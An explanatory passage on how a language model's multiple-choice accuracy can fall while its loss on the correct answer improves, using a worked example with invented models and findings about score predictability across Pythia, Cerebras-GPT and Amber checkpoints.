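On a multiple-choice test, a model can also get worse while its loss on the correct answer improves. Schaeffer and colleagues trace how this happens by following the steps from loss to accuracy:

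1. Take the log-probability of the correct option, which is the loss with its sign reversed.
2. Convert it to a probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of all the listed options, which gives the correct option's share.
4. Mark the question right if the correct option has the largest share.

The first two steps use only the correct option, and the last two also use the wrong ones. The table shows these steps for one question and three invented models.

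| Training compute | Correct option | Wrong options | Loss | Share | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.010 | 0.004, 0.003, 0.003 | 4.61 | 0.50 | right |
| Medium | 0.040 | 0.050, 0.005, 0.005 | 3.22 | 0.40 | wrong |
| High | 0.300 | 0.050, 0.030, 0.020 | 1.20 | 0.75 | right |

The loss improves steadily, but the model's answer changes from right to wrong and back to right. From low to medium compute, the correct option becomes four times as likely, while one wrong option becomes more than twelve times as likely.

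The study measured how closely each score followed compute on individual questions. Step 3 weakened the correlations most, causing the drop described earlier in the proportion of questions with a strong correlation, from about 90% to 40%. Using the Brier score instead of the probability share made little further difference, but using accuracy weakened the correlations again. The full ordering, from log-probability as the most predictable score to accuracy as the least, held in at least 82% of the combinations of benchmark, model family and summary statistic.

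This study plots scores against training compute, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, rather than against time within a single run. The Pythia results combine eight model sizes with eight checkpoints each, and the Cerebras-GPT results come from seven models of different sizes. The closest the study comes to tracking a single run is a set of 13 checkpoints from one model, Amber. The correlations therefore show how well a score tracks compute across a family of models, but not when a particular model changes how it divides probability among the wrong options.

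Researchers could study that in a single run by recording the losses on all four options, which are known in advance. DPO is harder to study this way because the response that gains probability may be one that nobody thought to track.

Even when averaging over many questions, we still need the wrong options' shares on each question. Suppose the correct option has a share of 0.40 and the others have 0.35, 0.15 and 0.10. Moving 0.10 from the second wrong option to the first makes the answer wrong, but moving 0.10 the other way leaves it right. If each change happens on one of two such questions, the average shares stay the same, but accuracy on those questions falls by half.

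Schaeffer and colleagues suggest predicting accuracy by fitting a separate trend to the probability of each wrong option on each question. Such trends may exist, since the probabilities of correct and incorrect options tended to rise together as compute increased on several benchmarks. But because the wrong options' probabilities vary so widely, the researchers leave open whether anyone could extrapolate the trends accurately.
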